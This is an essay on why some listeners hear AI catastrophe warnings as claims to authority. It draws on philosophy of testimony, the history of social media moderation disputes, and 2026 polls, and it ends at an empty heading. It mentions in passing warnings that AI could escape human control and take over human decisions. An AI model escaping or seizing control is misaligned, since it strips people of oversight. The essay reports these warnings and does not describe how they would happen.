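# How AI risk warnings are received as bids for epistemic authority

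## What it means to hear a warning as a claim to authority

Researchers, company heads and politicians have warned for years that artificial intelligence could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Some listeners treat such a warning as information about a danger, like a flood forecast. Others hear it as a bid for power, because they think a small group of experts or executives is claiming the right to decide what is true and, with it, who may build what.

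Two political figures responded differently to a burst of AI risk warnings in September 2026. One warning came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He resigned publicly, accusing Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and of "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, took this as information. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he hoped that "warnings like these" would help colleagues see the need for regulation. David Sacks, a podcast host who advises President Trump on AI, suggested with his co-hosts that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season, as Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026).

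### Four parts of a warning

A warning like Coxon's can contain four separate things:

- a claim of fact: AI systems will soon be able to do enormous harm;
- a request to be believed: accept this because someone who worked inside the laboratories says so;
- a demand on conduct: the companies should stop racing;
- an implied answer to who should decide: someone other than the companies' own managers.

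A speaker's request to be believed is easy to miss because the grammar doesn't mark it. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes a distinction that some philosophers draw between asserting something and telling it to someone. An assertion gives the listener evidence to weigh like any other, while telling also invites the listener to trust the speaker, roughly "Take my word for it!", and the speaker takes over the burden of checking. Not all philosophers accept the distinction, but it fits AI warnings well. As Axios pointed out, the big laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before anyone else sees them, so their staff are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot inspect and must either take on trust or disregard.

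Speakers often don't say who should decide, and listeners fill in their own answer. Coxon names nobody in the lines Fortune quoted. Senator Bernie Sanders's answer was Congress, and he promised a bill to pause AI development. Trump's answer was himself. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he dismissed the danger, yet in the same series of posts named a "STRONG AND SMART" president as the only guardrail AI needs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an explicit answer that November, writing that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". But Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) makes clear that Amodei was replying to a news report that had already put a much more alarming answer into circulation. The report described people inside Anthropic who thought advanced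 AI might eventually take over some decisions from humans.

A listener can accept the warning's claim of fact and reject the rest. Imagine a security engineer who has tested AI models herself and concluded that they could do catastrophic damage. She agrees with Coxon about the danger, but she relies on her own evidence and thinks little of his. She opposes a slowdown because she expects a foreign rival to use the time to pull ahead, and she would not want Congress, the White House or Anthropic to make the decision. Her views are consistent because "AI could cause a catastrophe" does not by itself imply "believe me", "slow down" or "let this body decide". To accept the first, she would also need a reason to rate Coxon's word highly. To accept the second, she would need to think that the reduction in danger outweighs the drawbacks of slowing down, and to accept the third, she would need to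 think that the body would decide well.

Real listeners can accept some parts of a warning and reject others. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thought the fears overblown but still told the laboratories to slow down. He opposed a system of government approval and wanted product liability, meaning lawsuits after harm, to discipline the companies. So Sacks doubted the size of the danger and accepted the demand on conduct, but disputed who should decide.

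Warnings about misinformation and AI catastrophe both come from speakers with special knowledge who describe harms that most listeners cannot check. Preventing those harms would require restricting what people may say in the case of misinformation, and what companies may build in the case of AI.

### Epistemic authority

Epistemic authority is standing to be believed on a subject, so that others replace their own judgement with yours. This idea of replacement comes from political philosophy. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that a legitimate authority's order replaces the considerations for and against an action instead of being weighed alongside them. For example, a driver follows a police officer's signal to turn into a side street without weighing it against her own theory of the traffic.

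The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this from action to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. On her account, if I treat someone as an epistemic authority, the fact that they believe something gives me a reason to believe it that "replaces my other reasons" rather than adding to them. Philosophers call this preemption. Baril's review of the book lists a companion condition, content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. I am justified in deferring this way if I carefully judge that I will do better by believing the authority than by working the question out myself.

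The main argument for preemption, which goes back to Raz, is based on track records. Suppose an expert answers 90 in 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a layperson answers 60, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 42 of the questions, and the expert will be right on 36 of those. If the layperson always follows the expert, she gets 90 right. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she gets only 75, because each time she overrules the expert on a hunch, she is more likely to be wrong than right.

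One objection to preemption is that the layperson may have a good reason that the expert never considered. Jäger retells how the philosopher Józef Bocheński, as a trainee pilot, carefully worked out a route and an altitude for a long flight. His instructor called the plan nonsense, named a different route at a much lower altitude, gave no explanation and took off. Bocheński followed, but it is hard to see why his calculations should have counted for nothing. The same arithmetic supports the objection, since the expert is right about 93% of the time when the layperson agrees and about 86% when the layperson disagrees. The layperson's opinion is too weak to overturn the expert's verdict, but it helps in judging how far to rely on that verdict, and preemption means ignoring it.

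Defenders of preemption reply that if a layperson can check a claim as well as the expert can, the claim is no longer in the expert's domain and the expert has no authority over it. Jäger rightly finds this odd, since an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible tonight would lose her authority on the point as soon as anyone looked up and saw it. Jäger proposes instead that people give an authority's word special weight while still considering their own reasons, which seems right, at least for claims as contested as those about AI. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) discusses what duty to believe experts remains if preemption is rejected, but philosophers have not settled the question. A person who declines to take an AI researcher's word is therefore not breaking any agreed rule of rational conduct.

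Psychologists use the same term more loosely. Arie Kruglanski, who studies how ordinary people form beliefs, uses "epistemic authority" for any source a person treats as reliable, whether or not it deserves that trust. The source can be a doctor, a priest, a television host or oneself. This sense helps predict how an audience will react to a warning, but judging whether they are reacting well requires the stricter sense, in which the speaker must really know more than they do.

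Anyone who tells another person something makes a small claim to authority. Jäger quotes Michael Welbourne's remark that the teller "to that extent assumes the mantle of authority", and this holds even for telling someone the time. So a listener who hears a claim to authority in an AI warning is right, but people disagree about how large the claim is and what it covers. Authority is limited to a domain, and knowing how AI models behave is different from knowing how a country should govern them. Still, knowledge is sometimes a legitimate basis for power. A town gives its fire chief the right to order people out of a building because the chief knows about fires. Suspicious listeners think AI companies are trying to turn their knowledge into power without the public's consent.

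Jäger cites Benjamin McMyler's observation that one can obey an authority without trusting it to have commanded the right thing, but cannot believe a speaker without trusting them to tell the truth. A driver can keep to a speed limit she thinks is idiotic, but she cannot believe a forecaster she thinks is a liar. Wright (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues*, concludes more generally that the two kinds of authority differ too much for Raz's arguments to apply to belief. A government can therefore enforce an AI rule on people who think the warning behind it was a fraud, but nobody can force them to believe the warning.

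### The three parts of source credibility

Source credibility is how competent, honest and well-meaning a speaker seems to an audience. Aristotle thought that a persuasive speaker needed practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will, and modern researchers keep identifying much the same qualities.

Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, tested whether ordinary readers judge competence, honesty and goodwill separately. They had 237 people, mostly young and well-educated Germans, read a blog post by an invented scientist about an invented drug to improve mental performance. The readers then rated the scientist on 18 pairs of opposites, such as "competent–incompetent" and "honest–dishonest", using a seven-point scale. After the researchers dropped two pairs that fitted badly, the ratings fell into three clusters, which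 they named expertise, integrity and benevolence. The same structure fitted the ratings of a new sample of 345 people.

The clusters overlap unevenly. Ratings of honesty and goodwill were closely correlated (0.63, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Competence and goodwill were much more loosely correlated, at 0.37, and the figure fell to 0.16 once the researchers held honesty constant. Readers could think a scientist very able but not especially kind. The study used an invented blogger, who is very different from the head of an AI company, so the exact numbers should not be generalized far. But the pattern helps explain complaints about AI warnings. Axios observed that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Hypocrisy is a charge against the company's honesty, and marketing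 is mostly a charge against its goodwill. Neither is a complaint about its engineers' competence, so a longer list of their qualifications would not answer the critics.

Motive matters so much because the source of a warning is a person. Zagzebski allows that even a thermometer can be an authority in her sense, but a thermometer has nothing to gain from being believed. Baril notes that when the authority is someone telling us something, we need to trust the speaker's sincerity as well as their accuracy.

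### Suspicion and its neighbours

The imputed motive is the reason a listener thinks the speaker has for giving a warning, whatever the real reason is. A suspicious listener might think the speaker wants money, votes, attention, or rules that hurt a competitor.

Disbelief needs no such opinion, because a disbeliever thinks the claim of fact is wrong, perhaps honestly wrong. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reported that Sacks told an interviewer that worry about AI "is becoming a panic". He was expressing disbelief, since people in a panic are mistaken and usually sincere. When Sacks and his co-hosts talked of a "psyop", they were expressing suspicion. A person can hold both views, but different evidence bears on each. A demonstration that an AI system can do the dangerous thing ought to sway a disbeliever. It may not sway a suspicious listener if the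 company that gave the warning also ran the demonstration, because that listener wants to know who paid for it and who gains.

A suspicious listener can also accept a warning as true while objecting to the speaker's reasons for giving it. For example, someone can think that AI is dangerous and that the companies are using the danger to get rules written in their favour.

Indifference is different from suspicion. Axios sketched a mid-career manager who uses AI as a search engine and for tidying up emails, and who does not see what the fuss is about. This manager has not thought about the matter enough to form a theory about Anthropic's motives. Suspicion also differs from reactance, the anger and counter-arguing that follow when people feel a freedom is being taken from them, though one can set off the other.

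Suspicion of AI warnings is probably most easily confused with distrust of AI itself, because the same people often seem to have both. In August 2026 Amodei denied that warnings by AI leaders were the main reason the public viewed AI badly. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he blamed "a crisis of trust" that went back decades, in which ordinary people assume that companies, governments and the technology industry are working on some new way to cheat them. Amodei has an interest in this diagnosis because it clears his own warnings of most of the blame, and the passage offers no measurements to support it. Still, the attitude he describes is coherent, since a voter can fear AI, resent the data centre down the road, and for much the same reasons take Anthropic's warning for a sales pitch. A pollster who asks this voter only about AI will learn that the voter is worried about it,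 but not what the voter thinks of the people giving the warnings.

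## The precedent: how warnings about misinformation came to be called censorship

Some of this distrust is older than the AI warnings. Donald Kendal, a columnist for the conservative outlet The Blaze, wrote in 2026 that the American right had grown more suspicious of the companies building AI "after years of fights over social media censorship". Those fights were over content moderation, in which platforms remove, label or demote users' posts. As Justice Amy Coney Barrett recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Facebook began fact-checking and demoting misleading posts about elections in 2016, and from 2018 it removed false health claims, such as ones about the polio vaccine in Pakistan. In 2020 platforms applied the same methods to a pandemic and a presidential election, and two of their decisions went badly wrong.

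### The laboratory leak and the laptop

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook demoted posts suggesting that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, which it classed as conspiracy theories. In February 2020, 27 prominent scientists published a statement in the medical journal *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. They declared no competing interests, although Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A year later Facebook began removing such posts altogether, a policy it reversed in May 2021. American agencies later disagreed on the question Facebook had treated as settled. The FBI and the Department of Energy judged a leak more likely, the department with low confidence, while others leaned towards a natural origin.

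It is harder to say whether the government made Facebook do it. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Murthy*, quoted a Facebook executive's explanation that "we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more". Barrett, writing for the majority, noted that Facebook announced its expanded COVID-19 policy in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with the platform. Both accounts can be right if Facebook was responding to the "others" or guessing what a new administration would want, though neither possibility fits a simple story of officials giving orders.

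Three weeks before the 2020 election, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son, had reportedly left at a repair shop. Twitter blocked links to the story and Facebook limited its spread because they suspected a Russian hack-and-leak operation, which the FBI had warned platforms might happen. Days later, 51 former intelligence officials wrote that the story had "the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation", but admitted that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Twitter soon lifted its block. Newspapers later authenticated many of the emails, and federal prosecutors used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024.

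The former officials had no evidence to offer in their letter, so they were asking to be believed almost entirely because of their experience. Once the emails turned out to be real, a reader could only conclude that their experience had misled them or that they had wanted to help a candidate.

Both errors concerned matters of great public interest, and Republicans felt they had lost out each time, though two errors don't show that platforms were usually wrong about which posts were false.

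### The Disinformation Governance Board and the Twitter Files

At first the critics mostly attacked private companies. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains only the government, so companies could remove what they liked and the complaint had little legal force. That changed in April 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. Nina Jankowicz, the disinformation researcher who led it, told Congress in *Statement of Nina Jankowicz* (2025) that the board had no budget, no operational authority and no full-time staff except her. Its job was to coordinate work the department was already doing and to set standards for its dealings with outside groups. Within hours of the launch, critics called it a "Ministry of Truth".

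The department halted the board in May and, as CNN (2022) reported, formally terminated it on 24 August. A review led by Michael Chertoff, a Republican former head of the department, and Jamie Gorelick, a Democratic former deputy attorney general, had found no need for it. According to the Georgetown Free Speech Project's *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation*, they also advised that the department must still be able to address disinformation that threatens national security. Jankowicz concedes that the board was "poorly-named". The word "governance" made it easy to assume that officials would decide what was true, and corrections from the department and the White House did not dispel that assumption.

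In December 2022 Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, gave a group of writers, including Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger, access to the company's internal messages. They published a series, the Twitter Files, that combined scattered complaints into a single theory. They alleged that academics passed unwelcome posts to federal agencies, which pressed Twitter to remove them, and they called this network the "censorship-industrial complex". One of their main targets was the Election Integrity Partnership, in which the Stanford Internet Observatory and other research groups tracked false claims about the 2020 vote.

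Jankowicz calls the series a smear campaign and lists errors in it. One is the claim that the partnership "censored" 22 million tweets. The researchers had tracked that many and picked out 2,890, about 0.013%, as serious breaches of Twitter's rules. Twitter took no action on nearly two-thirds of those. Her figures come from the Stanford observatory, which had a reputation to defend, but counting a tweet plainly isn't censoring it. By the same figures, Twitter did act on about a thousand tweets after the researchers picked them out.

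Federal officials also took part in such reporting. Barrett noted that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, forwarded outside parties' reports of election misinformation to platforms until mid-2022. In its messages, CISA typically added that it would neither favour nor penalise a company for how it handled the reports. Jankowicz answers that researchers have their own First Amendment right to tell a platform or a government what they have found. That seems legally correct, but it doesn't settle whether it was wise for a federal agency to forward the reports.

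### What the Supreme Court decided and left open

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies for allegedly pressuring platforms into suppressing speech. In July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, ordered several agencies to stop urging platforms to remove protected posts. An appeals court narrowed the order but kept its main restriction. On 26 June 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision by six votes to three.

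The majority decided only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, a personal stake that a court order could protect. Because they wanted to stop future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them in response to one of the officials they had sued. Barrett concluded that they couldn't. Platforms had moderated similar posts before officials got involved, and had told the White House several times that a post it complained about broke no rule. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, came closest to tracing a past restriction to the government. But Facebook had started restricting her before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the CDC, and those contacts had largely subsided by the time she sued.

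Barrett also thought that many of Doughty's factual findings were "clearly erroneous". For example, a White House official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had pointed him to a portal for reporting similar problems. Doughty had described this as a "streamlined process for censorship requests".

The majority found no adequate link between the officials and these plaintiffs' injuries. It did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment, or when government encouragement turns a company's decision into the government's own, and it accepted that officials had played a role in some of the platforms' choices. Defenders of the researchers sometimes overstate the ruling. For example, Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, wrote there in *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*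 (2026) that the Court repeatedly found "no evidence" of any actual censorship effort.

Alito, who thought Hines did have standing, called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional". He quoted a March 2021 email in which Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, accused Facebook of "hiding the ball". Andy Slavitt, a pandemic adviser, told the company that the White House was considering its options on "what to do about it". Officials publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what users post. Facebook promised to remove groups that disproportionately promoted sensationalised content about vaccine risks, although it acknowledged that users' stories about their own experiences were often true.

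The House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024) extends the same accusation to Google and Amazon, and to the censorship of books. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote to the committee that the government's pressure had been wrong. Officials clearly put heavy pressure on Facebook, but nobody has established how many posts the company removed as a result.

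### The charge becomes government policy

By June 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory had spent more than a year answering lawsuits and congressional demands for documents. That month the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling it. Stanford denied that it was closing the observatory, but the observatory's best-known leaders left and its election work ended. Techdirt blames the litigation for these losses.

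Hines and Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, had brought one of the suits against the researchers and their institutions. It lasted more than three years, until Doughty himself dismissed it in 2026. He found no evidence that the researchers had flagged Hines's post to Facebook. The post was about ending the public health emergency, a topic the election project did not monitor. His finding came about two years after the observatory had given up the work.

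On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and instead let users write and rate corrections through a system called Community Notes. He said that the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. Fact-checkers replied that they had only added information, and that Meta decided what to do with the posts. Two weeks later, on his first day back in office, President Trump made the charge of censorship the government's official position by signing an order entitled "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the order repudiated what Trump considered the Biden administration's coercion of social media companies.

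Officials then acted on the charge of censorship. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that countered foreign disinformation. In *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025), the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called the office's predecessor "an un-American assault on free speech". The same week the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for work on misinformation.

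TIME's *New U.S. Visa Restrictions Target Foreign Officials Over Social Media ‘Censorship’* reports that in May Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who threaten to arrest Americans over posts or demand that American platforms adopt global moderation rules. Techdirt's *Your Job Was Stopping CSAM?* (2025) describes a later, much broader instruction to deny skilled-worker visas to people who had worked in fact-checking or in trust and safety, the platform departments that handle abuse as well as falsehood. The German broadcaster DW reported that in December the State Department also barred Thierry Breton, formerly the European Union's top technology regulator, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

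A group of technology researchers sued, and on 14 July 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy, concluding that it probably violated the First Amendment by punishing one side of a debate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026) describes the ruling from the perspective of the plaintiffs' lawyers. The institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* adds that some noncitizen researchers had halted or narrowed their work for fear of deportation. Boasberg accepted that the government may have a legitimate interest in excluding foreign officials who censor Americans. The case was still going in November, when the court granted the researchers' request to confirm that its order covered a disputed paragraph of the policy, according to the docket in the institute's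 *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

The original Missouri lawsuit ended in a settlement in March 2026. The agreement bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening to punish platforms that don't suppress protected speech. It lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' accounts, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. Officials may still give platforms information and call a post wrong, as long as they make no threat.

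*Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), from Sen. Eric Schmitt's office, presents the settlement as a conclusion that the government had censored Americans. But the settlement came without a court ruling on that question. In 2023 Doughty and the appeals court both found that officials had probably coerced or significantly encouraged the platforms. Those findings were preliminary, and the Supreme Court reversed the order that rested on them without deciding whether they were right. The plaintiffs then settled with an administration that had agreed with them since its first day. *Justice Department Settles Lawsuit* (2026), from the U.S. Department of Justice, similarly presents a settlement that May with Alex Berenson, a writer critical of COVID-19 vaccines. In it, an official asserts that government-encouraged censorship had suppressed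 "wide swaths of protected speech".

### The academic dispute over misinformation research

Some of the sharpest criticism of misinformation research came from scholars rather than its political opponents. *Misinformation on Misinformation* (2023), by Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi, argued that researchers and journalists had exaggerated the problem. Outright false news is a small part of what most people read. People don't believe everything they see online, and surveys can overstate how many hold a false belief, because respondents guess when they don't know. Much of the apparent influence of false stories may also reflect existing beliefs, since people often seek out stories that suit what they already think.

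Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, posed a dilemma about how to define misinformation in *Misinformation researchers are wrong* (2024). If the term covers only clear falsehoods, misinformation is fairly rare and mostly reaches people who already agree with it. If it also covers true but misleading content, misinformation is everywhere, including in respectable newspapers and in social science. But deciding what is misleading takes judgement about what matters and what was left out, and experts bring their own politics to that judgement. On this view, a researcher who classifies content as misleading claims epistemic authority where nobody has it.

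Ullrich Ecker and colleagues replied in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (2024) that false beliefs are common and harmful even about facts established beyond reasonable doubt, such as that the Holocaust happened and that there was no widespread fraud in the 2020 election. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues added in *Liars know they are lying* (2024) that researchers can sometimes identify deliberate deception without deciding whether a disputed claim is true, for instance when a speaker's private messages or sworn testimony contradict their public statements.

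Both sides can find support in a 2024 *Science* study of Facebook by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They estimated that unflagged vaccine-sceptical content did 46 times as much to reduce Americans' willingness to be vaccinated as posts that fact-checkers had flagged. Much of the unflagged content was accurate reporting of rare deaths under alarming headlines. Misleading content mattered a great deal, as Ecker's side would expect, but most of it could not have been removed as false, as Williams argues.

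Ecker and Lewandowsky seem right about election fraud, and Williams seems right about the origin of the virus. The trouble came when platforms and experts treated a question like the virus's origin as if it were as settled as the question of election fraud.

### How the charge reached AI

Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, described a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. The names he listed for it included "trust and safety" and "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. He treated content moderators and people worried about extinction as one opponent, without arguing that they want the same thing.

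Republicans in Congress made the connection in more detail. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Harriet Hageman, a congresswoman from Wyoming, summarised a House Judiciary subcommittee report of February 2024, which accused the National Science Foundation of funding AI tools to censor speech "at scale". In its follow-up report that December, "Censorship's Next Frontier", the subcommittee was also suspicious of AI regulation. A Senate Commerce Committee document makes the most direct argument, which applies to any AI regulator, whatever its stated purpose. It warns that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were turning from social media to AI, and it advises members considering new AI agencies to remember CISA, which Congress created to protect national security and which, in the committee's view, became "an unaccountable censorship agency".

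In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then cited censorship when he renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the Commerce Department, tested advanced models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with developers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Trump's January order had used the same phrase, accusing the previous government of infringing free speech "under the guise of combatting" misinformation.

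Lutnick gave no example of anything the institute had censored. FedScoop observed that the new centre's main role looked much the same as the institute's. The centre's listed tasks include evaluating AI for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

In July 2025 Trump signed an order on "woke AI", which told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The administration's AI plan, published the same day, recommended removing references to misinformation from the government's guidelines on AI risk. In June 2026 Rep. Harriet Hageman introduced a bill that would let citizens sue federal employees who coerce or even "encourage" an AI company to change its models' answers on the basis of viewpoint. *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), from her office, describes the bill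 as an extension of her earlier proposal on social media. On its face the bill would not stop an official from asking a company to block instructions for making a pathogen, since that has nothing to do with viewpoint. But an official who fears being sued may avoid requests that are close to what the bill prohibits.

These documents record how politicians and one investor connected the two subjects. Kendal's column suggests that some conservative readers connect them too, but it is one writer's impression.

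### Where the analogy fails

Requiring a developer to test whether its model helps with biological weapons takes only the developer's time and money, and doesn't hide anyone's opinion the way removing a post from a platform does.

Content moderation and AI safety overlap when it comes to what a model will say to its users. Developers use much the same training methods to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent as they do to stop it from voicing a political opinion. Someone who saw the term "misinformation" expanded to cover the laboratory-leak theory can reasonably ask what will keep "safety" from expanding too. That concern is a good reason to define the dangers narrowly, though it doesn't cast doubt on whether they exist.

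Misinformation researchers mostly worked at universities and non-profit groups, and their critics accused them of political bias. Many AI warnings, by contrast, come from companies that sell AI, so a suspicious listener is more likely to assume a commercial motive. The researchers could answer that only the platforms, which made the decisions, had the power to remove anything, but Anthropic can't say that about its own models.

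The consequences of mistakes also differ. When Facebook reversed its policy on the laboratory leak, it could let people post about it again the same day. If governments ignore warnings about AI that turn out to be right, there may be no way to undo the damage, whereas if they halt development over warnings that turn out to be wrong, people go without useful technology for as long as the halt lasts.

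A fact-checker judges what someone else has said, whereas a person who warns about AI makes their own prediction, which opponents are free to answer. When Facebook removed laboratory-leak posts, people who thought the experts were wrong lost part of their audience. By contrast, Bernie Sanders's proposed pause on AI development would not stop David Sacks from calling worry about AI a panic.

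## Measuring how many people suspect the motive behind AI warnings

When David Sacks calls the AI warnings a "psyop" on a popular podcast, it is hard to tell how many of his listeners agree. American pollsters asked about AI constantly in the autumn of 2026, but they mostly asked whether people feared the technology or disliked the companies. A poll on AI can measure at least five things:

- worry: how dangerous someone thinks AI is;
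- trust in the speaker: whether they would rely on, say, the head of an AI company;
- imputed motive: why they think the speaker is giving the warning;
- support for a remedy: whether they want a pause, a safety test or a new law;
- salience: how high they rank AI among the issues that matter to them.

A person can hold some of these views without the others. A nurse might think AI could kill millions, distrust Dario Amodei but accept that he means what he says, and want the government to regulate his company, yet still vote based on grocery prices.

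### Worry and trust

The longest-running survey questions are about AI in everyday life. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, up from 50% a year earlier. People can be more concerned because of deepfakes or a lost job, so this measure is a poor guide to how they receive a warning about extinction.

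Two pollsters asked directly about human survival that September. Public First, a London firm working for Politico, surveyed 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. These figures add up to 63%, the number given in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, though news reports rounded it up to two-thirds. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

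In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Many Americans seem to fear AI mainly because of who might control it.

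Quinnipiac also asked how much people trust the leaders of AI companies. Of the respondents, 3% had a lot of trust, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. The 74% with little or no trust may have been thinking of the executives' wealth, politics or products rather than their warnings.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of 1,277 adults worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The question combined worry with trust, because to agree, a respondent had to think both that AI could do serious harm and that the companies were falling short.

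Quinnipiac's two totals, 73% worried and 74% distrustful, must describe many of the same people. At most 27% of the sample were not worried, and at most 26% were not distrustful. Even if those two groups had no members in common, they would make up only 53% of the sample. The remaining 47%, at least, were both worried and distrustful:

73 + 74 − 100 = 47

The true figure could be as high as 73%. At least 47 of every 74 distrustful people, or nearly two-thirds, were worried about human survival, so most people who distrust AI executives don't conclude that the danger is made up.

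### The question about motive

Public First was the only one of these pollsters to ask why AI leaders give such warnings. About half of its respondents thought that leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity genuinely believe it, 26% thought the warnings were marketing, and about a quarter gave neither answer. Landymore reported the marketing answer as "a marketing stunt", while Anadolu Agency described it more mildly, as marketing to make AI products appear more powerful or important.

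The two answers can both be true, since an executive can believe that AI might kill everyone and also notice that saying so makes the product sound impressive. When pollsters let people name several motives, many do. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults a yes-or-no question about each of four purposes AI companies might have for encouraging AI's use. Of those adults, 78% said yes to "give themselves more power" and 71% said yes to making scientific and medical advancements. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 49% said yes to both, so about half the country or more thought the companies had both a selfish motive and a public-spirited one.

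Marketing is also only one of the motives a listener might suspect. No answer fitted people who thought the companies wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to their own advantage, or people who agreed with Sacks that the warnings were tied to the election. The 26% could therefore understate suspicion in general.

The CBS poll asked why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it. Its 78% figure therefore doesn't measure how many Americans think the warnings are a bid for power, although it sounds much closer to that charge. It does suggest that many people would find the charge plausible if they heard it.

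The Politico poll's published totals don't show whether the people who answered "marketing" think the danger is imaginary. In the poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 37% didn't, and either group is large enough to contain all of the 26% who said "marketing". The share of Americans who both see at least a moderate risk and think the warnings are marketing could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 26%. A table of one answer against the other would give the exact figure. Without one, Sacks can present the 26% as people who see through a false alarm, and a critic of the companies can present them as people who think the danger is real and the companies are exploiting it for profit.

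Combining the two polls is more informative, but the result is rough because the samples were different and Quinnipiac published its results two weeks after Politico. If both samples resemble the country, 74% of Americans have little or no trust in AI leaders and about half think the leaders who warn are sincere, so at least 24% must hold both views. Similarly, at least 48% must distrust AI leaders without calling their warnings marketing, so distrust of the leaders is far more common than suspicion of their warnings.

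People can reasonably believe a speaker's warning without trusting the speaker to deal with the danger. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers from 1,087 adults that spring. It quoted the claim by Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. His warnings made an impression on many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to do so. Several mentioned, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it, though a significant minority thought his intelligence and track record made him better placed than most to manage the risks.

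### Support for a remedy

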